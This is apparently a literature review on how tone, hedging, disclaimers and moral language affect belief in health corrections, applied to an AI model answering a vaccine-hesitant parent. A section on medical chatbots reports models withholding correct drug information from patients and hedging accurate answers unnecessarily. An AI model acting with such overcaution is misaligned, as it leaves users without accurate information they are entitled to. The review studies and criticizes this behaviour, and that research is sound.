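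In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 people in the UK, Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues (2021) expected viewers to resist a health message less when it came from a child, who has little social authority, than when it came from a mother or a family physician. They made three versions of the same animated video about sugar, one with each narrator. Viewers considered the physician more expert, qualified and reliable than the child. Yet reactance and agreement with the message were almost identical across the three versions. Reactance was 1.99 out of 5 for the child, 2.03 for the mother and 1.95 for the physician. All three versions provoked more reactance than a video about sunscreen (1.76) or earthquakes (1.56).

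This suggests that people can resist a speaker who lacks authority, which matters for an assistant that nobody has to obey. It provides little evidence about tone, though, because the researchers varied who was speaking but not how they spoke. Average agreement was also above 4 out of 5 with every narrator, so a more credible narrator had limited room to raise it.

Within each group of meat-eating students, those with a lower opinion of vegetarians supported eating meat more strongly, as one would expect if dislike of the speaker leads people to reject the message. But the group that Minson and Monin had prompted to think worse of vegetarians supported eating meat slightly less than the other group, at 4.92 against 5.15 out of 7.

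Minson and Monin suggest that these students had already dealt with the threat by disparaging vegetarians, whereas the others answered the questions about meat right after imagining the judgment and so became defensive. Another 37 students who faced no such threat averaged 4.85, which fits that explanation. But the difference was unexpected and statistically marginal, and the questions were mostly about attitudes. The result is more useful as a warning about correlations than as evidence that insulting a messenger makes people open-minded, because a survey of either group alone would have suggested that dislike leads to rejection.

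Tkotz and colleagues cite contrary research in which people agreed less with verbally aggressive politicians than with calmer ones. Politicians often ask audiences to trust their judgment, so dislike of the speaker may reduce agreement more than it would for a statement with a checkable source.

### Patronizing advice and insulting corrections

Van Meurs and colleagues ran the largest direct test of patronizing wording described so far, with 1,947 adults from a panel recruited at random from the Dutch population register. Everyone read the same facts about healthy and unhealthy drinks. One group read only the facts, another read a version that also stressed the institutions behind them, and a third read a version that stressed the institutions and used pedantic, commanding language. The researchers based the wording on real campaigns but exaggerated it slightly. They give "*Everyone should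 know this*" as an example of health information that can come across as patronizing.

They measured seven outcomes:

- perceived threat to freedom
- reactance
- attitude to cutting down on sugary drinks
- intention to cut down
- feeling unlike the people behind the information
- opinion of those people's expertise, honesty and goodwill
- attitude to nutrition information in general

Compared with the plain facts, the patronizing version worsened only perceived threat, which rose by 0.14 from an average of 2.26 on a seven-point scale (a *d* of roughly 0.1). Opinion of the source improved by 0.19.

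The patronizing text always came with the institutional references, so their prestige could have hidden any damage it did. That seems unlikely to explain the overall result, because the version with institutions and no patronizing language improved opinion of the source by the same 0.19, so the patronizing language apparently didn't reduce the improvement.

The effect differed by education, which the average does not show. Among people with higher vocational or university education, the patronizing version raised reactance by 0.22 points and worsened attitudes to cutting down by 0.20. It did neither among less-educated people. Van Meurs and colleagues had predicted the reverse, and suggest that better-educated readers may be quicker to perceive condescension or may resent the suggestion that they lack knowledge. They tested 14 such differences and found four, so this one needs to be replicated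 before anyone relies on it.

The subject may also have been too uncontroversial to be a good test. About four in ten participants said they didn't drink sugary drinks, and those who read only the facts already strongly favored cutting down. None of the seven outcomes measured whether readers found the text patronizing or believed the facts. The experiment shows that mildly patronizing advice does little harm when most people agree with it. That result may not apply to a parent who fears that a vaccine will injure her child.

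The milk experiment did measure belief, and it used a myth that some participants held. Agreement that raw milk is more nutritious averaged 4.22 out of 7 among people who saw only the false post, 3.11 after a neutral correction, 3.31 after a sympathetic one and 3.15 after an insulting one. Agreement was therefore only 0.04 points higher after the insulting correction than after the neutral one, and both lowered it by more than a point.

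Participants did not find those insults very strong. They rated the incivility of the insulting replies at 4.08 out of 7, just past the midpoint, compared with 2.81 for the neutral ones. They also judged the original post to be less civil when rude replies followed it, but the rudeness did not affect how they judged the facts.

One likely reason is that the replies in *Do the right thing* included links to the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration, so readers didn't have to rely on the word of a stranger who called people idiots. Citing sources might protect an assistant's credibility in the same way. The readers were also only onlookers, whereas researchers have since tested a chatbot that talks down to the user directly.

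Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, addressed corrections to 2,228 participants who had said they would share a false story. The strength of the wording and the level of detail made minimal difference to whether participants replied to the correction or accepted it. This weakens the objection that only bystanders are unaffected by tone, but the study did not vary contempt.

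### Moralizing without rudeness

Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, tested the effect of telling people what they should do, separately from the effect of insulting them. They showed 1,526 US adults a social media post about a study of face masks and COVID-19. One version gave only the findings. The other added the study's recommendation that everyone in the US should start wearing masks immediately.

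The researchers expected the recommendation to reduce trust. They reasoned that someone can believe a pool is safe to jump into and still object to being told to jump, perhaps because she has a phone in her pocket. Unlike a plain fact, advice depends on an assumption about what the person wants.

The recommendation made no clear difference to any of the five outcomes. Trust in the information averaged 5.11 out of 7 with the recommendation and 5.03 without it, and the scientist's credibility averaged 4.96 and 4.87. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as *d* = 0.14. Liberals may have trusted the author more with the recommendation and conservatives more without it, but this pattern appeared on only one of the five outcomes and was barely statistically significant.

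This is fairly good evidence that a single polite "should" doesn't discredit the facts beside it, even on a divisive subject. But the post didn't call anyone selfish for going without a mask, so it doesn't fully test moralizing. *The cost of attributing moral blame* comes closer. It concerns campaigns about animal suffering in factory farming, and concludes that blaming people makes them more defensive and may be counterproductive. It suggests informing people about the harm while relieving them of responsibility for their past actions.

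However, people can become defensive without disbelieving what they are told. The research on sustainable choices also separated moral reasons from rudeness, but it measured what people thought of the speaker and whether they would imitate the choice. To find out whether a moral verdict makes people doubt a fact, researchers would need to vary the verdict and the rudeness independently, then ask whether people believe the fact. None of these experiments did all three. The parent might react quite differently to "parents who refuse are putting other people's babies at risk" and "selfish parents who refuse are putting other people's babies at risk", but these results can't show whether either sentence would change what she believes about autism.

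## Hedges and disclaimers: when caution weakens a correct claim

Developers could make an assistant sound less bossy or superior by having it sound less sure of itself. Kalny and Walter's experiments give some support for this, since uncertain wording left readers feeling less angry and less threatened. But uncertain wording might also make an answer easier to dismiss.

### Three things called hedging

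Some hedges report real uncertainty. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the best estimate was that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, but the true figure could have been between 10% and 34%. Giving the 17% without the range would have overstated how much was known.

Other hedges are a form of politeness. A friend who knows that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism might still answer a parent who says it does with "I'm not sure that's right", because "that's wrong" sounds harsh. The parent can't tell from those words that the friend has no doubts.

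If an assistant adds a disclaimer such as "I am an AI and can make mistakes" to every answer, users learn nothing from it about any particular answer.

### Calibration in words

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Words like "likely" can also be well or badly calibrated, though less precisely, because people interpret them differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a tool that converts hedges into confidence scores, which lets researchers compare how sure a model's answers sound with how often they are right.

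An answer can sound less sure than it should, as well as too sure. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested an answer about the location of the 2016 Summer Olympics that read "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil". The hedge was unnecessary because the Games were indisputably held in Rio.

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 990 right. If it hedges every answer, a user who discounts hedged answers will doubt all 990 correct ones and still won't know which 10 are wrong. If it hedges only the 20 answers it is least sure of, and these include the 10 errors, the user will doubt only 10 correct answers and will know which 20 to check.

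"May cause" is a special problem because it has two meanings. "Alcohol may cause cancer" can mean that scientists haven't settled whether it does, which is false, or that alcohol causes cancer in some drinkers but not others, which is true. Rohde and colleagues mention differences in people's susceptibility as one possible reason for using softer language. "Alcohol raises the risk of cancer" already allows for those differences, and adding "may" casts doubt on the link.

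A parent who reads "the MMR vaccine may not cause autism" could wrongly conclude that the question is still open, or that the vaccine causes autism in a few children and her daughter might be one of them.

### "Causes" and "may cause"

In the alcohol experiment by Rohde and colleagues, firm wording made people more certain of the link with cancer, even though it also raised reactance. The researchers used four statements (alcohol causes cancer, contributes to the risk of it, increases the risk or is linked to it), each with and without "may". They also measured perceived risk and how much people drank. The table shows the effect of leaving "may" out, in points on five-point scales. The net figures for the two groups of drinkers are the sums of the published direct and indirect effects.

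| Outcome | Direct effect | Effect through reactance | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of the link, all participants | +0.54 | −0.11 | +0.43 |
| Certainty of the link, non-heavy drinkers | +0.80 | −0.10 | +0.70 |
| Certainty of the link, heavy drinkers | +0.31 | −0.13 | +0.18 |
| Perceived risk, all participants | +0.37 | −0.13 | +0.24 |

Reactance, which here included annoyance, offset about a fifth of the direct gain in certainty and about a third of the gain in perceived risk.

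Of the two questions, the "perceived risk" one comes closer to measuring acceptance, because it asked how likely people thought it was that alcohol causes cancer. The net gain of 0.24 is a small effect (*d* ≈ 0.2). Both questions began "Based on this message", so the answers partly reflect what people took the message to mean.

About 29% of participants were heavy drinkers, defined as having more than 14 drinks a week (7 for women) or having binged in the past month. The firm wording raised reactance about as much in heavy drinkers as in other participants (0.26 and 0.27 points). The main difference was that the plain statement itself convinced heavy drinkers less. Each point of reactance also went with a larger drop in certainty among them (0.50 against 0.35), though the indirect effect in this smaller group was not statistically significant. By these estimates, the firm wording still worked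 better for heavy drinkers, but by a smaller margin. Rohde and colleagues found no such differences between the groups on perceived risk.

The two groups' figures come from a separate statistical model and don't average exactly to those for all participants. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether the "may" version taught people anything. That version might have, because only a third to a half of US adults know that alcohol can cause cancer.

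### Polite doubt in a correction

Unlike the alcohol experiment, the one by Martel et al. tested hedging on people who had just been caught in a mistake. They recruited 2,228 people and showed a correction only to the 1,589 who said they would share at least one false headline. The correction looked like a public comment from another user. The direct version began "No way do I believe this article—it's definitely not true." The hedged version began "I'm not sure about this article—it might not be true." Both then cited Snopes, a fact-checking site.

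People found the hedged comment less aggressive and more polite, and they thought slightly better of the person who wrote it, but the hedging had almost no effect on their beliefs. When asked how accurate the headline now seemed, participants averaged 3.54 on a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant much less accurate than they had first thought, with no clear difference between the two wordings (a regression coefficient of 0.02, *p* = .456). Separate raters judged how far people's written replies accepted the correction. Replies to the hedged version scored only 0.06 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = .051).

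Martel et al. warn that their estimates are too imprecise to prove that the wording makes no difference. The hedge was also fairly harmless. Unlike "may" in the alcohol experiment, which weakened the claim itself, "I'm not sure" described the commenter's own opinion. The sentence about Snopes stayed firm, so readers could ignore the commenter's doubts and rely on the fact-checkers.

The experiment also didn't include a plainly worded version. "No way" and "definitely" are emphatic, so it compared too much certainty with too little. If both put people off, the experiment could find no difference between them.

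### Hedged, plain and emphatic answers

Wu and colleagues did include a plain version. They had 304 US adults rate 24 claims on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI's answer to each, and then adjust the slider. Half the claims were matters of opinion, and half were factual claims that the AI always answered correctly. Hedged answers used phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", emphatic ones used words such as "undoubtedly", and plain ones used neither.

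| Wording | Average movement towards the AI's position | Answers after which people moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 22.7% |
| Plain | 15.6 points | 17.6% |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points | 17.5% |

The plain answers moved people about 50% further than the hedged ones, a gap of 5 points. The gap between the hedged and emphatic answers was 2.6 points, so an experiment without plain answers would have missed the larger difference. Plain answers were also more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides, but emphatic answers were not. The differences were larger among people who were initially unsure of their view.

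Participants misidentified the AI's position about equally often with all three wordings, so they probably understood the hedged answers but gave them less weight.

These figures combine the factual claims with the opinions, which had no accurate answer to accept. Some people who moved away from the AI's view may have done so for no particular reason, rather than because its answer backfired, since no group rated the claims twice without seeing an answer. The hedges were also stronger than a single "may". Even so, this is the most direct evidence here that hedging makes an assistant's answers less convincing, and it suggests that adding emphasis is a poor way to fix that.

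### When the uncertainty is real

How an assistant reports uncertainty affects whether people trust the information. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. The unemployment text reported an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work in the UK. Some participants read only the estimate. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

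| Average rating | Estimate only | With a range | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain without clearly reducing trust in it. The sentence reduced trust in the number a good deal (*d* = 0.75) and in the writers a little (*d* = 0.28). The range probably did less harm because it showed that the uncertainty was only about 5% either way, while people who read the sentence had to guess how large it was. In a second experiment, the sentence again lowered trust in the number but not in its source. Changing "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot" did not clearly change how uncertain the number seemed.

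Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the COVID-19 hospital figure. Even a range as wide as 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number only slightly and didn't affect trust in its source. A sentence saying only that there was "some uncertainty" lowered trust in both. Earlier research they review found that single words such as "around" or "estimated" had no effect on trust.

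People react differently to numerical ranges. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Some loss of trust in an uncertain number is reasonable because the number is less informative, but it becomes a problem when people imagine more uncertainty than there is.

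An assistant could truthfully tell the parent that "scientists can't be completely certain", because no study can show that a risk is exactly zero. She would then have to guess how much doubt remains, and a frightened parent might guess high. Reading that researchers found no association among 2.5 million children would give her evidence for judging the risk. These experiments tested statistics rather than claims about causes, so applying them to her question is an extrapolation.

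### Confidence signals from language models

A language model's hedges would be most useful if they appeared only on its mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a test of this arrangement in a joint task. People accepted 59% of the AI's wrong contributions when there were no hedges and 34% when each wrong one was hedged. Acceptance of correct contributions barely changed, from 79% to 74%.

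The researchers could do this because they knew which contributions were wrong. When they placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct contributions. Acceptance fell by about 16 points on the errors the model had flagged and by about 18 points on correct contributions. Neither drop was statistically significant, and there was no sign that these hedges helped people tell correct contributions from incorrect ones.

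In a larger study, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Many of the answers came with a label, percentage or sentence signaling high or low confidence. One low-confidence sentence, attached to a calculation using Newton's second law, read "There may be disagreement in the math world".

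People rated answers with a low-confidence signal as slightly less accurate than those with a high-confidence signal, at 3.62 against 3.77 out of 5. The low-confidence signal lowered ratings of correct answers, where the doubt was unwarranted, about as much as ratings of incorrect ones, with no clear difference between the two. The effect was small (*d* ≈ 0.16), but it was as large as the effect of correctness itself. Participants weren't good at spotting errors unaided, and also rated incorrect answers at 3.62 and correct ones at 3.77.

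The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust in the chatbot fell by 1.42 points when the answer was wrong, and errors presented with high confidence did the most damage. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious signals may be the safer choice. That makes sense for a drug dose the model might have got wrong, but much less for Newton's second law or the MMR vaccine, where error is unlikely and caution makes users less likely to believe a correct answer.

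People also disagree about what a confidence signal means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its work, so she wouldn't need to.

More precise uncertainty signals aren't always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens (the words and word fragments that models produce) made people agree with the AI more often. The paper warns that such signals can increase acceptance without helping people detect errors.

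Readers may not notice a mild hedge. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) had 115 people rate 15 answers from a medical chatbot. Average ratings of how confident the chatbot sounded ran from 4.00 to 5.84 out of 7 for the answers meant to sound confident, and from 3.92 to 5.71 for those meant to sound tentative. But accuracy, tone and disclaimers varied together, and everyone saw the answers in the same order, so the study can't isolate the effect of tone.

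### What is known about disclaimers

Estimates of how often assistants add disclaimers vary widely between studies. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that the share of medical answers containing a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, though the 2022 figure comes from a single model. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* used a much broader definition and found a disclaimer or a referral to a professional in 99% of answers.

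In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) counted disclaimers and recommendations to see a professional separately in 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health. About 85% of the answers recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% included a statement that the model was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. Twenty-one models included such a statement in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. A suggestion to see a professional isn't always a disclaimer, since it may be the best advice available for someone with severe depression.

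The models' caution also depended on who was asking. They recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians describing the same cases. With patients, they also often left out correct information rather than hedging it. Only one drug has US approval for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question about what they would recommend, the models named it in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked about medication specifically, the figure rose to 79%.

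These counts don't measure how disclaimers affect readers, and the evidence on that is limited. Denecke and Gabarron found no consistent pattern. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer, and from about 41% to 88% for answers without one.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found that the placement of a disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. But the study had only 52 participants, and the measure evidently didn't capture much, since those who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.23 to 3.40 for those who saw one. Some participants trusted the answer more because they took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which suggests a possible effect but doesn't establish one.

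Larger experiments also don't isolate the effect of a disclaimer. Zhou, Tu and colleagues compared detailed explanations of AI's risks with a standard disclaimer rather than with no disclaimer. In the study by Warren and colleagues, every answer about the blood-pressure drug ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional. People rated those answers as less accurate than the others, but they may be warier of medical answers.

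In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) randomly added a disclaimer to some answers from voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, then asked people what they would do next. They chose medical problems that had previously led the assistants to give potentially harmful advice. The experiment therefore tested whether a disclaimer protects people from bad answers, and did not measure whether it makes them doubt accurate information.

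To answer the parent's question, researchers would need to give readers the same correct answer, add a standard disclaimer for half of them, and measure belief before and after. None of these studies did this. The disclaimer might make the parent doubt the answer, or she might skip over it as she would a cookie notice. Researchers would also need to test more than one exchange, because someone who has seen "I am an AI and can make mistakes" 200 times may not react to it as a first-time user does.

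## Vaccine communication: tone, format and uptake

Health agencies have long worried that correcting a vaccine myth could strengthen belief in it. Much of that worry comes from two American experiments. In both, the correction made people's beliefs more accurate, but some of those people became less willing to vaccinate.

### More accurate beliefs, weaker intentions

Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues randomly assigned 1,759 American parents in the summer of 2011 to read one of four pro-vaccine messages or a text about feeding birds (*Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, 2014). One message was the CDC's explanation, almost word for word, that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. It made parents less likely to agree that some vaccines cause autism. But it also made the third of parents with the least favorable attitudes to vaccines less likely to say they would give a future child the MMR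 vaccine.

Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?*, found the same pattern with 1,000 adults and the myth that a flu shot can give you the flu. Of these adults, 43% thought the myth was at least somewhat accurate. Intention to get vaccinated dropped only among the quarter who were most worried about side effects. The table shows the estimated change in each sceptical group, from no correction to correction.

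| Group | Belief in the myth | Intention to vaccinate |
|---|---|---|
| Parents least favorable to vaccines (MMR) | 8.9% to 5.1% strongly agreed | 70% to 45% very likely |
| Adults most worried about side effects (flu) | 70% to 51% thought it accurate | 46% to 27% at least slightly likely |

Both corrections would have seemed successful judged by belief alone, but harmful judged by intention alone.

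Nyhan and colleagues suggest that the sceptical parents defended their attitude by thinking of other concerns. A parent might concede the point about autism and then start thinking about seizures. Nyhan and Reifler also suggest that a myth may express a general dislike of vaccines rather than cause it. That would explain why removing the myth didn't raise intentions to vaccinate, but not why they fell.

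Neither experiment tested tone, since neither compared harsher and gentler wordings of the same facts. The text was ordinary CDC prose with no source named. If the drop in intention to vaccinate was real, a politer correction might not have prevented it.

The backfire effect in the two experiments may not have been real. The sceptical groups were small, with roughly 120 parents per message in the first experiment and 80 people per message in the second. When Kathryn Haglin repeated the flu experiment in 2017, the correction again reduced belief in the myth, but intentions to vaccinate did not fall. Other researchers have mostly failed to find backfire among people whose worldview a correction challenges. Nyhan argued in a 2021 article that backfire does not explain why misperceptions last.

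### Repeating the myth and frightening people

Another theory is that corrections backfire because they have to mention the myth, which makes it more familiar. People might later remember the myth but forget that it was false. On this theory, even "the MMR vaccine does not cause autism" would be risky. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) found only one clear demonstration of the effect, in an unpublished manuscript. People in that study read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine and half an hour later misremembered a substantial proportion of the myths as facts.

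*Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala, 2017) compared three ways of correcting vaccine myths: a list of myths and facts, boxes of facts with icons, and frightening material. Ecker and colleagues repeated this well-known study and found no backfire. FORRT's entry on the study in a database of replications lists no other attempt.

One result of the 2011 experiment does fit the definition of backfire on belief. Parents who saw photographs of children with measles, mumps and rubella became more likely to believe that vaccines cause autism. Among the parents least favorable to vaccines, the estimated share who strongly agreed rose from 8.9% to 12.6%. A mother's story of her baby's hospitalization with measles also raised the share of that group who thought serious side effects from the vaccine very likely, from 7.7% to 13.8%. The effect of the photographs was barely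 statistically significant, and Ecker and colleagues looked for backfire caused by fear and didn't find it. Still, an assistant that answers a question about autism with a vivid account of a dying child takes a risk that a plain answer avoids.

### A fact that annoys people

Experiments on climate change have had mixed results on whether people react against a bare report of what scientists think. Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, tested such a message about COVID-19 vaccines. In June 2022 they told some of 1,051 Polish adults that 97% of medical scientists consider the vaccines safe and effective. The others read that 97% consider regular oral hygiene essential for healthy teeth and gums.

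The vaccine message raised reactance by 0.42 points, a little under half a standard deviation. People reported more annoyance, a stronger sense that others were imposing opinions on them, and more thoughts about why they disagreed. The message contained no command or criticism, so its tone is very unlikely to have been the cause. But the study compared vaccines with toothbrushing, and after two years of argument about COVID-19, any message about the vaccines may have annoyed some people. The increase could therefore reflect irritation at the subject, at hearing that scientists agree, or both.

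Czarnek and Kossowska found no link between this reactance and changes in vaccine attitudes in an unplanned analysis, which was limited to the 508 people who had answered the questions both before and after the message. The only link they found was with willingness to have a booster shot, among people who had read about teeth. The message didn't change attitudes or intentions on average, and it didn't backfire.

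The message did change one factual belief. People's estimates of how many medical scientists consider the vaccines safe and effective rose by about 10 percentage points, toward the figure given in the message. Among participants who answered only after the message, estimates rose by 16 points for those with little trust in scientists and by 7 points for those with high trust. People with little trust also reacted against the message more strongly.

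That is evidence, though not decisive, against the premise that resistance lowers belief in the claim itself. Distrustful people started with lower estimates and had more room to move, and some may have repeated a number they had just read. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because in an earlier experiment with 612 people, about two-thirds of the rise remained a week later. More importantly, people accepted the claim about scientists without becoming more convinced that the vaccines work. The parent might likewise learn that experts see no link between vaccines and autism and still believe in one.

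The earlier experiment also included a more diplomatic version. Before giving the 97% figure, it acknowledged that there was a lot of information about the vaccines and that public opinion was divided. It worked no better than the blunt version.

### Mandates and commands

Research on reactance to vaccine mandates isn't direct evidence about tone, because a law that requires vaccination removes a choice, while a speaker who says "you must vaccinate" but can't enforce it does not. Writers sometimes cite this research alongside studies of tone.

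In June 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (*Vaccination policy reactance*, 2021) asked 993 people in Germany to imagine that vaccination against it would be either compulsory or voluntary. Reactance averaged 3.44 out of 7 for the compulsory policy and 2.54 for the voluntary one. People who felt more reactance were less inclined to get a flu shot, which neither policy required. In a second experiment, with 579 Americans, those who felt more reactance to a mandate were more likely to say they would look for ways to avoid the COVID-19 vaccine.

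The average combines opposite reactions: the compulsory policy raised reactance by about 4.3 points among people who opposed mandates, while people who supported them showed more reactance to the voluntary policy. A voluntary policy takes nobody's freedom away, so the supporters were probably annoyed by a policy they disagreed with. Participants reported how frustrated, annoyed and disturbed they felt as well as whether they felt restricted, and studies of tone that use similar questions could also record ordinary disagreement as reactance.

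Some participants also read why high vaccination rates matter, either for protecting people who can't be vaccinated or for the economy. Among opponents of mandates, reading this explanation reduced the effect of the compulsory policy from 4.3 points to 3.5. Explaining the reason for a rule seems to help somewhat, but most of the objection is to the rule itself.

If a parent asks whether her daughter's school requires the MMR vaccine and it does, she may be angry at the school, the government or the assistant. Softening the answer to "the school encourages it" would make her less angry, but it would also misinform her.

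### Moral appeals and shame

Few vaccine experiments have tested shame directly. In a 2020 experiment that did, Erin James and colleagues showed Americans messages about a future COVID-19 vaccine. Some messages described vaccination as a way to protect other people. Others added a request to imagine how guilty, or how embarrassed and ashamed, the reader would feel after refusing the vaccine and infecting someone. Messages that appealed to protecting others and to the reader's reputation raised intentions to vaccinate and led people to judge refusers more harshly. A second experiment with a nationally representative sample confirmed the rise in intentions.

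This is evidence against the idea that moral language always puts people off. But the messages asked readers to imagine their feelings about something they hadn't yet done, and didn't call anyone selfish. The vaccine didn't exist yet, so no reader had a refusal to defend, unlike a parent who has already put off the appointment. The experiments also measured intentions rather than belief in a factual claim, so they can't show whether shame would make that parent doubt the evidence on autism.

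Sprengholz and colleagues found that explaining how vaccination protects others reduced resistance to a mandate. This explanation is also a kind of moral reason, though it lets readers draw the conclusion themselves. Together, these results suggest that mentioning other people's interests is less of a problem than judging the reader, but no experiment here compared the two directly.

### Motivational interviewing

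Some doctors and nurses who talk with parents reluctant to vaccinate train in motivational interviewing, a counseling method that helps people work through mixed feelings about a change. *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages: engaging the person, focusing on a topic, evoking the person's own reasons for change, and planning. The counselor expresses empathy, helps the person notice any gap between their goals and their behavior, doesn't argue when the person resists, and supports their confidence that they can act.

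A nurse might ask a parent what she has heard about the vaccine and repeat her worry back to her, then ask whether she would like to know what researchers have found and, afterwards, what she makes of it. This method is nearly the opposite of a lecture. Li and colleagues cite studies in which health professionals used it to reduce hesitancy about HPV and infant vaccines, but those professionals also gave people information, so the results don't show how much their way of talking contributed.

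The method also suits decisions better than factual questions. It was designed for choices where people have reasons on both sides, such as whether to quit smoking or book an appointment. Whether the MMR vaccine causes autism is a factual question, and asking parents for their own reasons could simply lead them to repeat the rumor.

### The empathetic refutational interview

Dawn Holford and colleagues developed the empathetic refutational interview partly to fill this gap. It has four steps, which might go like this with the parent:

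1. **Elicit the concern.** The nurse asks what worries her about the vaccine.
2. **Affirm what can honestly be affirmed.** Wanting to be sure that a vaccine is safe is reasonable, and a medical journal did once publish a report suggesting a link.
3. **Refute the misconception.** The report covered only 12 children, and the journal retracted it.
4. **Give the facts.** UW Medicine's study of the health records of more than 2.5 million American children found no association.

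The second step is to affirm her motive and her reason for worrying without affirming the false belief. The third is to say plainly that the belief is wrong.

Holford and colleagues (2024) tested the approach in four experiments, with about 2,500 people in total, using simulated conversations with a health professional. Participants found it more compelling than facts alone and had more trust in a professional who used it. But the approach adds both empathy and an explanation of why the myth is false, so comparing it with facts alone doesn't isolate the effect of tone. An explanation of what was wrong with the 12-child report might persuade the parent even if the nurse delivered it coldly.

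### Presuming and asking

Both interviews begin by inviting the parent to speak, which seems more respectful than telling her what will happen, but research in clinics suggests that this approach doesn't always lead to more vaccination. In a study published in 2013, the pediatrician Douglas Opel and colleagues filmed 111 conversations about vaccines between parents and 16 clinicians. About three-quarters of the clinicians' openings presumed that the child would be vaccinated, as in "Well, we have to do some shots." The rest asked for the parent's view, as in "What do you want to do about shots?"

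The odds that parents resisted vaccination were about 17 times as high when the clinician asked for their view as when the clinician did not. The plausible range ran from 1.2 to more than 250, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. When parents resisted and the clinician repeated the recommendation, 47% then agreed. In a later analysis of the same visits, parents who were asked for their view were less likely to accept the vaccines but more likely to rate the visit highly.

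Clinicians might have asked more tentatively when they already expected a parent to refuse, which would make asking look less effective than it is. Noel Brewer and colleagues avoided that problem in a trial published in 2017 by randomly assigning 30 North Carolina clinics to three groups. Staff in one group learned to announce that a child was due for the HPV vaccine, staff in another learned to open a conversation about it, and the third group received no training. Six months later, the share of 11- and 12-year-olds who had started the vaccine had risen by 5.4 percentage points more in the announcement clinics than in the untrained clinics. The conversation clinics did no better than the untrained ones.

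Higher vaccine uptake after an announcement than after a question counts against the view that deference always helps. Reactance theory might predict more resistance to an announcement, because it leaves parents less room to choose. One explanation for the higher uptake is that an announcement presents vaccination as routine, whereas a question makes declining seem just as ordinary. Another is that parents with no strong opinion find it easier to go along with a plan than to make one.

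Neither explanation requires parents to change their beliefs. A mother can agree to have her daughter vaccinated while still wondering whether the vaccine causes autism. A clinician can also presume that a parent will agree without preaching, since "she's due for her MMR today" contains no reproach and the parent can still refuse.

The two approaches can also be combined. Amanda Dempsey and colleagues trained clinic staff to start by presuming that parents would agree to the vaccine, and to switch to motivational interviewing if a parent resisted. HPV vaccination rose more in those practices than in comparison practices. But the staff also received fact sheets and other materials, so the trial doesn't show which part caused the increase.

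An assistant is in a weaker position than a clinician because it doesn't give vaccines and has no appointment at which to presume that the child will get one. But it can answer a parent's question directly instead of first asking how she feels about vaccines. Asking "What do you think the evidence shows?" could suggest that the answer is a matter of opinion, though it might sound respectful.

### A chatbot against a leaflet

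Three trials have tested chatbots that talk to people about vaccines. The most informative about style is *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026). It included 1,297 parents in the US, UK and Canada whose child was eligible for the HPV vaccine but, as far as they knew, had not received it. HPV (human papillomavirus) causes most cervical cancers.

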